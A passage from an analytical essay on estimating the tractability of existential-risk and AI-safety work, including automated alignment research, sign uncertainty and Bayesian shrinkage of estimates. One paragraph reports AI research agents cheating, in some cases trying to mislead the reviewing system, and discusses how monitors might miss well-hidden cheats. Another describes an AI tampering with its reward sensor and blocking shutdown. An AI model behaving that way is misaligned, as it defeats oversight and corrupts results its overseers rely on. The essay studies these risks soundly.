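Much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from feedback. They could find out within about an hour that an idea didn't work, while the people never found out in time to change anything. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference in a comparison of 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. That fits the view that, on problems like these, testing many ideas matters more than starting with a good one.

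In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the same ten failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is better evidence about leading systems than the tests on small models, but it is weaker in that the agent was optimising results on Petri, which also supplied the final score. In the main experiments, Petri had been a separate check.

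### From a benchmark to a share of the danger

For known failures in small models, this is a progress mechanism. Someone can spend a known amount, expect a measured improvement, and point to ten cases in which it happened. But the improvement is in scores on Chen and colleagues' tests, which they call proxies for misbehaviour in real use. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive the extensive further training on other tasks that developers routinely do.

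*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published on Anthropic's research blog, makes stronger claims than its later version, which drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The blog version also says that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. The later version refers to "pre-specified" benchmarks or evaluations, which is more accurate because humans still choose what to test.

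Turning such a result into a tractability score requires estimating how much of the danger comes from failures on the list and how much of the improvement lasts in real use. Suppose known failures account for 20% of the danger, doubling the field's resources closes 60% of the benchmark gap, and half of that improvement lasts. The doubling then removes 6% of the danger. If known failures account for only 1% of the danger and a tenth of the improvement lasts, it removes 0.06%. With these invented inputs, the same benchmark result gives answers that differ by a factor of 100. Better experiments on known failures can narrow the range for how much of the improvement lasts, but they can't show what share of the danger lies elsewhere.

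A failed test wouldn't settle this either. Suppose a company shelves a new model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests would have been valuable because they gave the company a reason to stop, but they would only have found a kind of failure the company already knew how to look for.

### Failures without a test

Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed, but alignment researchers have no similar estimate for kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues note that a failure may have no benchmark because it is new, very rare, or too minor in weaker models for anyone to have written one. Without a benchmark, automated researchers have nothing to optimise. Some failures may also appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, so a single observation could take far longer than the half-hour training runs in this study. Chen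 and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Part of the difficulty is that the study's own agents sometimes cheated, which a monitoring system detected in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheats resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods that the study reported as successes came from these 39 attempts. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the current model still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, though later models might not. Researchers can now study some of the behaviour they worry about, so Karnofsky's analogy with mice has become less apt since 2022 and his analogy with Armstrong has become more relevant.

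Ecologists have a standard method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and researchers could try it on cheating. If one monitor caught 30 cheats, another caught 20, and 15 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 30 × 20 ÷ 15, or 40. But this assumes that the monitors work independently and that every cheat has about the same chance of being noticed. An agent that was good at hiding would escape both monitors, so the estimate would be too low in the cases that matter most.

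Failed safety research is more dangerous when people believe it has succeeded. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from failing to find a solution. If researchers know they can't align the next AI system, they can at least decide not to build it. If automated research produces a convincing safety case with an undetected error, they will go ahead. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it, because important parts of alignment research require judgements that neither people nor AI systems can easily check. More spending could then produce more reassuring evidence without making anyone safer.

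To get some feedback on unknown failures, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation of AI systems, using only what people knew about earlier generations, and then comparing the predictions with what happened. Companies release new models several times a year, so researchers could test these predictions repeatedly, whereas nobody can rerun history to see whether a catastrophe would have occurred. If surprises became rarer over several generations, that would be some evidence that the list of failures was becoming more complete. It would be much weaker evidence about a failure that first appears in a system capable of doing irreversible harm, because by then it may be too late to add that failure to the list.

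## Work that might increase the risk

Some work that aims to reduce existential risk might increase it instead, a possibility that the arguments so far have mostly left out. *Sign uncertainty* means not knowing whether an action lowers or raises the risk. A tractability score that ignores this uncertainty can be far too high, and using it can even mean prioritising work that raises the risk.

Suppose a project has a 55% chance of cutting a risk by one unit and a 45% chance of raising it by one unit. The expected gain is 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.1 units. Someone who scores only the intended effect would report a whole unit, ten times too much. Someone who allows for failure but assumes failure is harmless would report 0.55. The result depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely. If the chance of helping is 60%, the expected gain doubles, and if it is 45%, the project does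 more harm than good on average.

In this example, people who knew in advance whether the project would reduce or increase the risk would go ahead only if it helped, for an expected gain of 0.55 units. Going ahead without knowing has an expected gain of 0.1 units, so a reliable answer would add 0.45, four and a half times as much. Proxy measures can rarely supply that answer. For example, a new training method closes the same share of a benchmark gap whether or not it also speeds up a dangerous race.

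The formula can represent harm as negative tractability, but the 80,000 Hours rubric can't, because its logarithmic scale cannot represent negative quantities. When tractability is negative, an extra dollar does the most damage on the most important and neglected problems. The possibility of harm also weakens MacAskill's argument about little-studied areas. If doubling a field has a 10% chance of solving 10% of a problem and otherwise makes the problem 2% worse, then on average it makes the problem 0.8% worse.

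There is little uncertainty about whether some work, such as cataloguing asteroids, increases the risk. AI research and political responses to danger are harder to judge because they affect what companies and governments do next.

### Bringing the danger forward

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen argues that alignment research can increase the danger by speeding up the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano began developing RLHF in the mid-2010s. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for the general public, and ChatGPT's success helped start a heavily funded race towards ASI.

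Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power ASI would confer, whether or not people stay in control of it. ASI might uncover what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and easy ways to kill most of humanity, such as an engineered virus. An aligned system might refuse to help, but other people could remove its safeguards or build a system that would help. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent.

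Nielsen also thinks that many technically minded people chose alignment because it seemed tractable, suited their skills and paid well. If he is right, the tractability criterion has led them into harmful work. They judged the tractability of one part of the problem, keeping control of AI systems, and neglected how their progress on it would affect the rest. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

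RLHF is good evidence that an alignment technique can help sell a product, but weaker evidence that the technique raised total risk. It raised total risk only if it made the race start noticeably earlier and the lost time matters more than the safety gained. The argument also depends on the existence of recipes for ruin, which Nielsen accepts he can't prove to people with different intuitions. If none exist, losing control of AI is a larger share of the danger and alignment is more valuable.

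The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single ASI ends up dominating the world, its alignment is what matters. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only one part of safety and that companies would do plenty of alignment work anyway. He thought past alignment work had probably made that outcome less likely but brought it closer. However, if companies would have done the work anyway, an extra researcher adds little to either the benefit or the acceleration, which weakens Nielsen's claim that alignment work does harm.

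McAleese (2022) takes the opposite view in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, describing AI safety research as probably "robustly positive", meaning beneficial across a wide range of scenarios. He says it is unlikely to backfire but gives no argument for this. His own estimates can be used to test the claim. He guesses that an ASI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Bringing ASI forward by a year would therefore raise the risk by about one percentage point.

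Suppose a safety project directly removes half a point of risk but also brings ASI forward. Losing three months of research time would add back a quarter of a point, so the project would still help. Losing eight months would add back about 0.67 points, so it would do harm. The effects balance at six months, or at about two days for a project a hundredth of the size. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, and nobody has measured acceleration this precisely, so his figures aren't enough to establish that safety research is robustly positive.

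Faster AI development also has some benefits, because an aligned ASI could help people manage other dangers. Using Ord's figures, McAleese puts the risk this century from engineered pandemics and other new technologies apart from AI at about 8%. He thinks faster AI development might reduce total risk if those dangers were growing, or were larger than the danger from AI. People who slow AI down therefore can't assume that delay is safe.

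A more practical reply is to choose safety work that adds little to capability, as Ren and colleagues propose, but this only partly answers Nielsen. RLHF helped ChatGPT by making its behaviour acceptable to users, the media and governments. A technique could leave every capability score unchanged and still speed up deployment by reassuring customers. Nielsen prefers to ask whether work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere, especially in governance and defence. He admits he can't see a complete path to success this way, and that even this work increasingly depends on the companies' AI.

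### Postponing a failure until it is worse

Safety work might also do harm by delaying an accident. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her to climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk would turn a few broken bones into a death. They apply the same reasoning to AI using four premises:

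- **Certain Failure:** an AI safety failure will occur.
- **Getting Worse:** the more powerful AI is likely to be when it first fails, the worse the world is likely to be.
- **Comparison:** AI is likely to be more powerful at its first failure if people provide safety measures than if they don't.
- **Common Decency:** people shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people shouldn't provide safety measures for AI. They offer it as a puzzle, because apparently sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths as a failure. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, since clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

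The effect of safety work depends heavily on what people do after the first failure. In an invented example, AI becomes steadily more powerful for ten years and is then permanently safe. A failure in the first year does one unit of damage, a failure in the second does two, and so on. The table compares three levels of safety for this case.

| Chance of failure each year | Expected damage if development stops at the first failure | Expected damage if development carries on regardless |
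|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.99 | 27.50 |
| 10% | 3.03 | 5.50 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

If development stops at the first failure, cutting the annual chance of failure from 50% to 10% increases the expected damage by about half, as the argument predicts. The cut does more harm than good unless it brings the annual chance below about 5%, and a cut to 1% makes the world much safer. A partial solution can therefore be worse than none, which isn't true of an all-or-nothing problem as usually understood. If development continues after a failure, every improvement helps, because an early accident doesn't prevent later ones.

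Cappelen and colleagues call the denial of Certain Failure "Optimism". Optimists think that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, and the table's last row has a 90% chance of no failure in the ten years. Cappelen and colleagues object that safety measures rely on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect control is far harder than random destruction. They add that even if AI systems became equally good at protecting people and harming them, a brief imbalance could be disastrous. These objections are much stronger if the danger never ends. Without the ten-year limit, the expected damage at the first failure would be 2, 10 and 100 units in the three rows, so better safety would always increase it. As with Thorstad's model, the conclusion depends on whether the dangerous period is temporary.

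Others might deny Getting Worse by arguing that people can limit the damage, for example by containing a system that misbehaves. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary protective measures can be valuable, such as handles fixed to the rock, which would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab. But they doubt anyone could limit the damage from a sufficiently powerful system.

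Cappelen and colleagues consider a further reply, "Holism", which says that the first failure isn't the only one that matters. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it also saves 2,000 lives. They treat this reply as a challenge to Comparison, but it fits Getting Worse better, because someone can agree that safety measures make the first failure larger and still deny that they make the world worse overall. Cappelen and colleagues respond that later AI disasters aren't certain, and that an early one might lead people to prevent them. They acknowledge that such cases are complicated. Their response is a reason to be unsure whether safety work is good or bad overall, which is much weaker than their original conclusion that people should withhold safety measures.

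### Harmful responses to a real danger

Nielsen recommends moving effort from alignment to governance, but governance can go wrong too. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that efforts to reduce a risk create new risks, and that an appeal to human extinction could justify almost any measure. Governments often use emergencies to escape normal legal limits, and temporary powers can become permanent. Cremer and Kemp worry about the worldwide surveillance and preventive policing that Bostrom proposes for dealing with technologies that could devastate civilisation. In one version of his proposal, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. Rulers could use such a system to entrench themselves, and a permanent global tyranny might itself count as an existential catastrophe.

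Cremer and Kemp's main historical example is the American response to nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war was used to justify giving the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack, and military secrecy grew enormously. They conclude that the country became less democratic without necessarily becoming safer. The claim about democracy is well supported, but they don't estimate how likely nuclear war would have been under other arrangements, so the example can't show that these measures raised the risk.

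They also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This is closer to evidence that a protective response can backfire. But the result is a correlation, and governments may use more of these provisions when a disaster is worse in ways the study didn't capture. The study also concerns disasters far smaller than an existential catastrophe.

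The dispute over research that makes pathogens more dangerous is a closer parallel to AI safety. Supporters of this research hope that learning how a virus could become more harmful will help people prepare, while critics fear that an accident or deliberate misuse could start a pandemic. Nielsen mentions a mousepox virus that scientists accidentally made lethal to vaccinated mice, which is good evidence that researchers can make a virus more dangerous without intending to. But it isn't enough to tell whether preparing for pandemics in this way raises the risk, which also depends on how often the research leads to useful protection and how often a dangerous virus escapes.

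Cremer and Kemp recommend submitting proposals to deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens, because they expect a diverse group to make fewer mistakes and to reject extreme measures. They also want people to consider bans on dangerous technologies, and cite the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed such research. A ban would avoid Nielsen's problem of safety work that speeds up AI, but enforcing one might require some of the surveillance that Cremer and Kemp fear.

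### Cluelessness

Giving to bed nets instead may not avoid this uncertainty. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), uses them as her main example of an action whose overall effect is unclear, even though their effect on malaria is well established. Preventing a child's death changes population size for decades, both directly and by affecting how many children people have. The combined effect on other people could be larger than the benefit to the child, and there are serious arguments about whether a larger population is good or bad. Outside funding might also make governments less likely to provide good health care themselves.

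Greaves separates this from a simpler kind of ignorance. Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which changes which children they conceive, and one of those children might become a dictator. But refusing to help is equally likely to lead to a dictator, so these possibilities cancel out in the expected value calculation. The arguments about population don't cancel out, because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*. A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejects her distinction and argues that the problem is worse than she thinks.

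The three routes to harm put much existential risk work in the same position. Alignment research might prevent a catastrophe or hasten one, and the reasons on each side are too different to cancel each other out. Stopping the work wouldn't remove the uncertainty, because AI development would continue and any money saved would go to something else with unknown effects.

One response is that a rational person should still settle on a probability. If they settle on 55% in the original example, the project has an expected gain of 0.1 units, and they can compare it with other projects as usual. Greaves thinks this may be correct, but explores the possibility that the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. If the range runs from 45% to 65%, the expected gain runs from −0.1 to 0.3. On a permissive rule, an action is acceptable unless some alternative is better at every probability in the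 range, so people may fund the project or not. On a strict rule, an action is acceptable only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range, so neither choice is acceptable. A tractability ranking needs a single number for each cause, and neither rule provides one.

### Doing acceptably well across many models

Another approach is to look for options that do reasonably well whichever view is right. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call this *robust satisficing*. It means deciding what outcome would be good enough and choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine it as a rule for cases where people can list plausible futures but have too little evidence to say how likely each one is.

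A study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert illustrates the method. They compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of both. They built a computer model, selected 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions, and varied the five assumptions that mattered most to the decision. In each scenario they measured a policy's *regret*, the gap between its result and the best policy's. They found that the combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and the new technology became either cheaper at scale or better understood as people adopted it.

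For existential risk, the scorer would need a separate tractability estimate under each model of how the danger works. The following table gives made-up estimates for three projects. Each number is the amount of risk removed by doubling the resources, so a negative number means that the project increases the risk.

| Project | Alignment is the main problem | Faster AI is the main danger | Partial safety backfires | State power is the main danger | Average |
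|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 10 | −4 | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Government monitoring of AI | 3 | 4 | 3 | −6 | 1 |
| Stockpiles of protective equipment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A scorer who treats the four models as equally likely would put alignment research first. If "acceptable" means that a project doesn't increase the risk, the stockpiles come first, because they are acceptable in every model, while alignment research is acceptable in only two. If "acceptable" means that a project removes at least 3 units, government monitoring comes first and the stockpiles come last. A scorer who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would also put alignment research first, because it is never more than 8 units worse than the best project, compared with 9 for the stockpiles and 11 for monitoring.

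Choosing the stockpiles for their robustness means giving up half the average gain of alignment research, which could be an enormous loss if the risk is existential. Doing nothing also never increases the risk in any model, so a rule that only forbids harm could never favour any of the three projects over inaction. The threshold therefore has to include some minimum benefit, and there is no obvious way to decide how large it should be.

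Mogensen and Thorstad discuss two objections to the method. The first is that measuring robustness may bring back the probabilities that people said they didn't have. A scorer could split the first column into separate models for short and long deadlines. If alignment research helps in both, it then avoids harm in three of five models instead of two of four. Choosing which models to list is therefore much like deciding how likely each one is. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that this objection may be answerable. The second objection is that people need a reason to settle for good enough when they could look for the option that most robustly does best. Here Mogensen and Thorstad draw a comparison with approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most marks wins.

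The method can also help people improve a project before they fund it. Analysts search for scenarios in which an option does badly and use them to design a better one. An alignment group that did badly only in the model where faster AI is the main danger might drop the research that makes products easier to sell and keep the research that detects hidden misbehaviour. Dropping that research would make the −4 in the table less negative, but it would also lower the 10 if, as with RLHF, some of the dropped research makes AI safer as well as more popular.

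## Setting a tractability number without a track record

A funder considering existential risk work has to judge its tractability without past results. Holden Karnofsky published several such judgements about AI between 2010 and 2016, first at GiveWell and then at Open Philanthropy. He initially advised donors against giving to the best-known organisation in the field. By 2016 he had made AI risk one of Open Philanthropy's main priorities, although nobody had measured any reduction in the risk in the meantime.

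### What changed Karnofsky's mind

In June 2010 GiveWell described the risks and benefits of AI as enormous, but did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors. The Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to work out how to ensure that an AI far more intelligent than people would have goals compatible with what people want. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, suggested developing "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. He conceded that it was hard to say what such tools were worth because nobody knew how long it would be before anyone needed them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

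Karnofsky set out his objections in 2012. He compared some of the Institute's work to trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet. He imagined the Institute finishing its theory, having it checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent people with relevant experience, and switching on an AI based on it. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and correct their mistakes. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

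If those two judgements are independent, they imply at most a 1% chance that a finished theory would both matter and work. Low odds alone can't explain why Karnofsky advised against donating, because even a 1% chance may be worth pursuing when human survival is at stake. He also thought the work might do harm. The Institute assumed that advanced AI would consist of *agents*, systems that act to achieve a goal. Karnofsky thought that *tools* would be much safer. His example was Google Maps, which calculates a route, displays it and leaves the decision to the user. He expected the Institute's work to have no effect, but thought that if it had one, it would increase the risk by encouraging people to build agents.

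Since the Institute was not repeating something that had worked before, he put a lot of weight on the competence of its staff. He wanted to see more impressive endorsements and some objectively recognisable achievement, such as a commercially viable invention, and he thought the Institute had passed up chances to test itself in this way. Such evidence of competence is a reasonable but partial substitute for a track record. An able team is more likely than a weak one to solve a soluble problem, but its ability is little evidence of whether the problem is soluble.

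Despite the Institute's weaknesses, Karnofsky called existential risk reduction fairly promising and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money into a fund until better organisations came along. Hardly anyone else was working on AI risk at the time, so a scorer could easily have judged the field by the Institute alone and given it a very low tractability score.

By 2016 Karnofsky was recommending the cause. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he had long considered AI risk important and neglected, and that tractability had been his biggest reservation. He had changed his mind for two main reasons. First, he now put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years, so he thought it less likely that the technology would change beyond recognition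 before current research could be useful. Second, he had talked to more people about open technical problems and come to believe that there was plenty worth doing however long AI took.

One of those problems concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. A system that plays video games can only raise its score by playing well, but a more capable one with access to the outside world might tamper with the sensor that reports its reward and then prevent anyone from switching the system off. Researchers could already try to design systems without this flaw. Karnofsky also hoped to get more people thinking about the risks, which could be useful later even if their first projects were not.

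He was therefore assessing different things in 2012 and 2016. The first was one organisation with one theory, and the second was a cause in which a funder could support many people and several kinds of work. The new evidence was about whether there was anything useful to do, not how much of the danger the work would remove.

### A threshold instead of a score

Karnofsky did not give AI risk a tractability number in 2016. He wrote that he saw "a reasonable amount of potential" if more people and institutions worked on the problem, and that this was enough given how important and neglected the problem was. He was using tractability as a threshold, while the 80,000 Hours rubric measures it as the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve.

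A threshold avoids false precision, but for a problem this large, a 10% chance of success and a 0.1% chance could both pass it. A funder choosing between AI and pandemics would need to know which estimate was closer to the truth.

Anyone who turned his argument into a score would also have to avoid counting the 20-year forecast twice. He used it to argue that the problem was more urgent, which raised its importance, and that present-day research was more likely to be relevant, which raised its tractability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and present-day research is useless otherwise. The scorer should then discount the value of the research by a factor of ten. Applying that discount under both importance and tractability would make the work look ten times less valuable than it is.

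When Karnofsky wrote, his staff had asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers and held 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk. Most of the researchers they spoke to had not spent much time on the risks. Their general support was some evidence that the technical problems made sense, but people who have hardly thought about a danger can't say much about how far research would reduce it. Karnofsky also listed the possibilities that he was in an echo chamber and that all planning for such a distant and poorly understood risk would prove futile.

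Open Philanthropy later acknowledged that it had no good way to compare its causes. It described its comparisons across focus areas as very intuitive, and asked outside researchers how to weigh small, hard-to-measure reductions in catastrophic risk against other grants. It could sometimes find a common unit, as when it compared a think tank on global development with direct cash gifts by estimating how many extra dollars the think tank's work would send to poor people. No such unit exists for comparing AI risk with criminal justice reform. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, the funder has since given tractability somewhat less weight, which makes the lack of a tractability number less of a problem but doesn't solve it.

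### Shrinking an estimate

Someone could object that the number hardly matters, because almost any chance of preventing extinction is worth more than a guaranteed ordinary benefit. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the Institute's supporters he met had relied mainly on this argument, although his 2012 assessment said that the Institute's most prominent people rejected it. He had already replied to the argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

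If one restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 averaging 4.75, most people would rightly trust the second rating more. The beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate handled this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to every beer's real ones. The same formula would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70. The less evidence there is for a rating, the closer the formula pulls it to the average.

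The same can be done with estimates of how much good a project does. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing how good such projects usually are, and combines it with the new estimate. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate is e with a normally distributed error of standard deviation t, the adjusted figure is

(m/s² + e/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

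The adjusted figure is an average of the prior and the estimate, with more weight on the more precise of the two. Suppose projects do 1 unit of good on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a new project will do 100. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 10, the estimate gets a hundredth of the prior's weight, and the adjusted figure is about 2. If the error's standard deviation is 100, the adjusted figure is about 1.01.

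A larger estimate can lead to a smaller adjusted figure. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has a standard error that is also X. The formula then gives X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 when X is 10 and 0.001 when X is 1,000. Karnofsky compared this with a common way of allowing for doubt, which is to assume a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless and multiply it by the remaining 0.01%. That method reduces an estimate of 1 million units to 100, whereas his formula reduces it to about a millionth of a unit.

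More independent evidence reduces the shrinkage. In the example with an estimate of 100 and an error of 10, four independent estimates of 100 would raise the adjusted figure from about 2 to 4.8, and a hundred would raise it to about 50. If all the estimates rest on the same assumption, the extra ones add very little. Estimates of AI risk often come from people who have read the same arguments and talked to each other, so ten similar figures may be little better evidence than one.

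The method applies directly to a tractability score. Suppose someone estimates that doubling a field would solve 10% of a problem, but the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Suppose also that the typical figure for comparable problems is 0.1%, and that most lie within a factor of ten of it. Because these errors multiply, the calculation uses logarithms, and the adjusted figure is about 0.25%. This lowers the score on the 80,000 Hours rubric from 6 to about 3. If most comparable problems instead lie within a factor of 100 of the typical figure, the adjusted figure is 1% and the score is 4.

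### Where the prior comes from

Those two answers differ only in how much the comparison problems vary, and nobody has a list of comparable problems to check. The same issue arose in a dispute about charities that treat schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. David Barry, a commenter on the GiveWell post, took a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity of this kind would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differed by a factor of ten. Barry suspected that the amount of variation was the real disagreement between GiveWell, which did not recommend the charities, and Giving What We Can, which did.

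The shape of the prior matters even more, because a normal distribution makes extreme values almost impossible. If project values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a project is worth more than 10 is less than one in 10²². Such a prior would have ruled out a project as valuable as eradicating smallpox. Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that people should adjust their estimates, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next. But he thought that neither a normal distribution nor a log-normal one, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed, was right for such extreme cases.

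The table shows how much the choice of prior changes the result. Each prior has a median of 1. In the first row, the error is as large as the estimate, and in the other rows the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of three. The log-normal prior has a standard deviation of a factor of three. The power law has the fattest tail, and under it projects that are ten times better are ten times rarer.

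| Prior | Adjusted median for an estimate of 100 | For an estimate of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.01 | 1.000001 |
| Log-normal | 10 | 1,000 |
| Power law | 30 | 300,000 |

With these figures, the log-normal prior replaces each estimate with its square root, so the largest estimates shrink the most. The power law divides any large estimate by about 3.3. Rougher estimates shrink more under all three priors. If the typical error is a factor of ten instead of three, the power law cuts the estimate of 1 million to about 5,000.

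Karnofsky's argument therefore justifies dismissing speculative estimates only if very good projects are extremely rare. A funder who thinks they are merely rare should still discount a claim that some project is a million times better than average, but may support the project anyway. However, the power law in the table has such a fat tail that its mean is infinite, so anyone who used it to calculate expected value would find every untested project infinitely good. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) used medians because very fat-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high means.

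If people choose a prior because its answers look believable, the calculation can't be independent evidence for those answers. Suppose someone estimates that an existential risk project is 10⁴⁰ times as good as giving cash to poor people, counting an enormous number of future lives, and that the typical error is a factor of 100. With a log-normal prior centred on cash gifts and a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the adjusted figure is about 225. With a standard deviation of one and a half orders of magnitude, it is about 250 trillion. Most people would find 225 more believable and keep the narrower prior, but they would then be choosing the prior to fit their existing opinion about the answer.

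Karnofsky refused to write down his prior. He thought he drew on far more experience than he could list, so a formula that included only what he could name and justify would be less accurate than his intuition. He preferred to state the intuition openly and let other people argue with it. This is candid, but a low score for existential risk work reached this way is as hard to check as the high score it replaces.

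### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the best-looking option makes the problem worse. Suppose a funder compares ten causes that are equally good, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of three, as often too low as too high. The highest estimate will typically be about five times too high. If the typical error is a factor of ten, the highest estimate will be about 35 times too high. The economists James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It can occur even if no individual estimate is biased, because an option is more likely to come top if its error is favourable.

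The curse favours the causes people know least about. If a funder can estimate the value of bed nets quite accurately, but the value of ten existential risk projects only to within a factor of ten, at least one of the projects will probably look better than bed nets even if none is. The effect would be the same if the funder chose whatever seemed most promising without writing down a number.

If every option has the same prior and the same typical error, shrinking the estimates leaves their order unchanged, so the funder should still pick the top option but expect less from it than the original estimate. The order can change when some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose cause A is estimated at 10, with a typical error of a factor of 10, and cause B is estimated at 5, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5. With the log-normal prior from the table, A shrinks to about 1.5 and B to about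 4.1, so B now ranks higher.

Ord replied to Karnofsky along these lines, arguing that the post treated two questions as one, whether to choose the option with the highest expected value and how to calculate that value. In his view, a shrunken estimate is a better estimate, and a funder should still act on it. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky and later co-founded Anthropic, thought this missed the practical point. Even if maximising expected value is the correct goal, he argued, people who try to do it by writing down probabilities and payoffs will often do worse than people who rely on heuristics, because the quantities are too hard to calculate.

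Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay by a former GiveWell analyst, goes further and rejects the proposed solution. Smith and Winkler propose describing the accuracy of the estimates, combining them with a prior and ranking the options by the result. This works well for an organisation that has made many forecasts and measured the outcomes. Philanthropists rarely have such records, and for new causes nobody could have collected them. The essay also argues that Karnofsky's intuitive adjustment shouldn't count as Bayesian, because anyone who had a prior could draw it and do the calculation, even if they couldn't justify the prior.

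The analyst's example of a "hazy" probability is the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain on a computer in his lifetime. He might say 1 in 10,000, then think again and say 1 in 100, then compromise on 1 in 1,000. He has learned nothing between the first guess and the third, even though the last figure looks like a careful middle estimate. It is easy to arrive at a tractability score for AI alignment in the same way.

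Open Philanthropy had a similar worry but drew a milder conclusion. It was fairly comfortable with the idea that the right probabilities could in principle capture every kind of uncertainty, though it doubted that people could find them by introspection in hard cases. Someone who is 50% sure that a friend will come to a party can ring the friend and ask, but someone who is 10% sure that transformative AI will arrive within 20 years may have no way to improve the estimate. It isn't obvious that the two estimates should carry the same weight in a decision.

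The essay recommends evaluating a project with several models, asking experts who think in different ways, and favouring work with observable results. Using several models resembles the robust satisficing that Mogensen and Thorstad examined. Favouring observable results rules out much of what an existential risk funder might want to support.

### Estimating the effect directly

A funder can also skip the three factors. Michael Dickens notes that donors fund particular projects rather than causes. He prefers to estimate what a project has achieved so far, adjust that estimate for the strength of the evidence, and then ask whether extra money would achieve as much. The funder then doesn't have to define where a problem ends, estimate how much has already been spent on it, or judge whether returns diminish.

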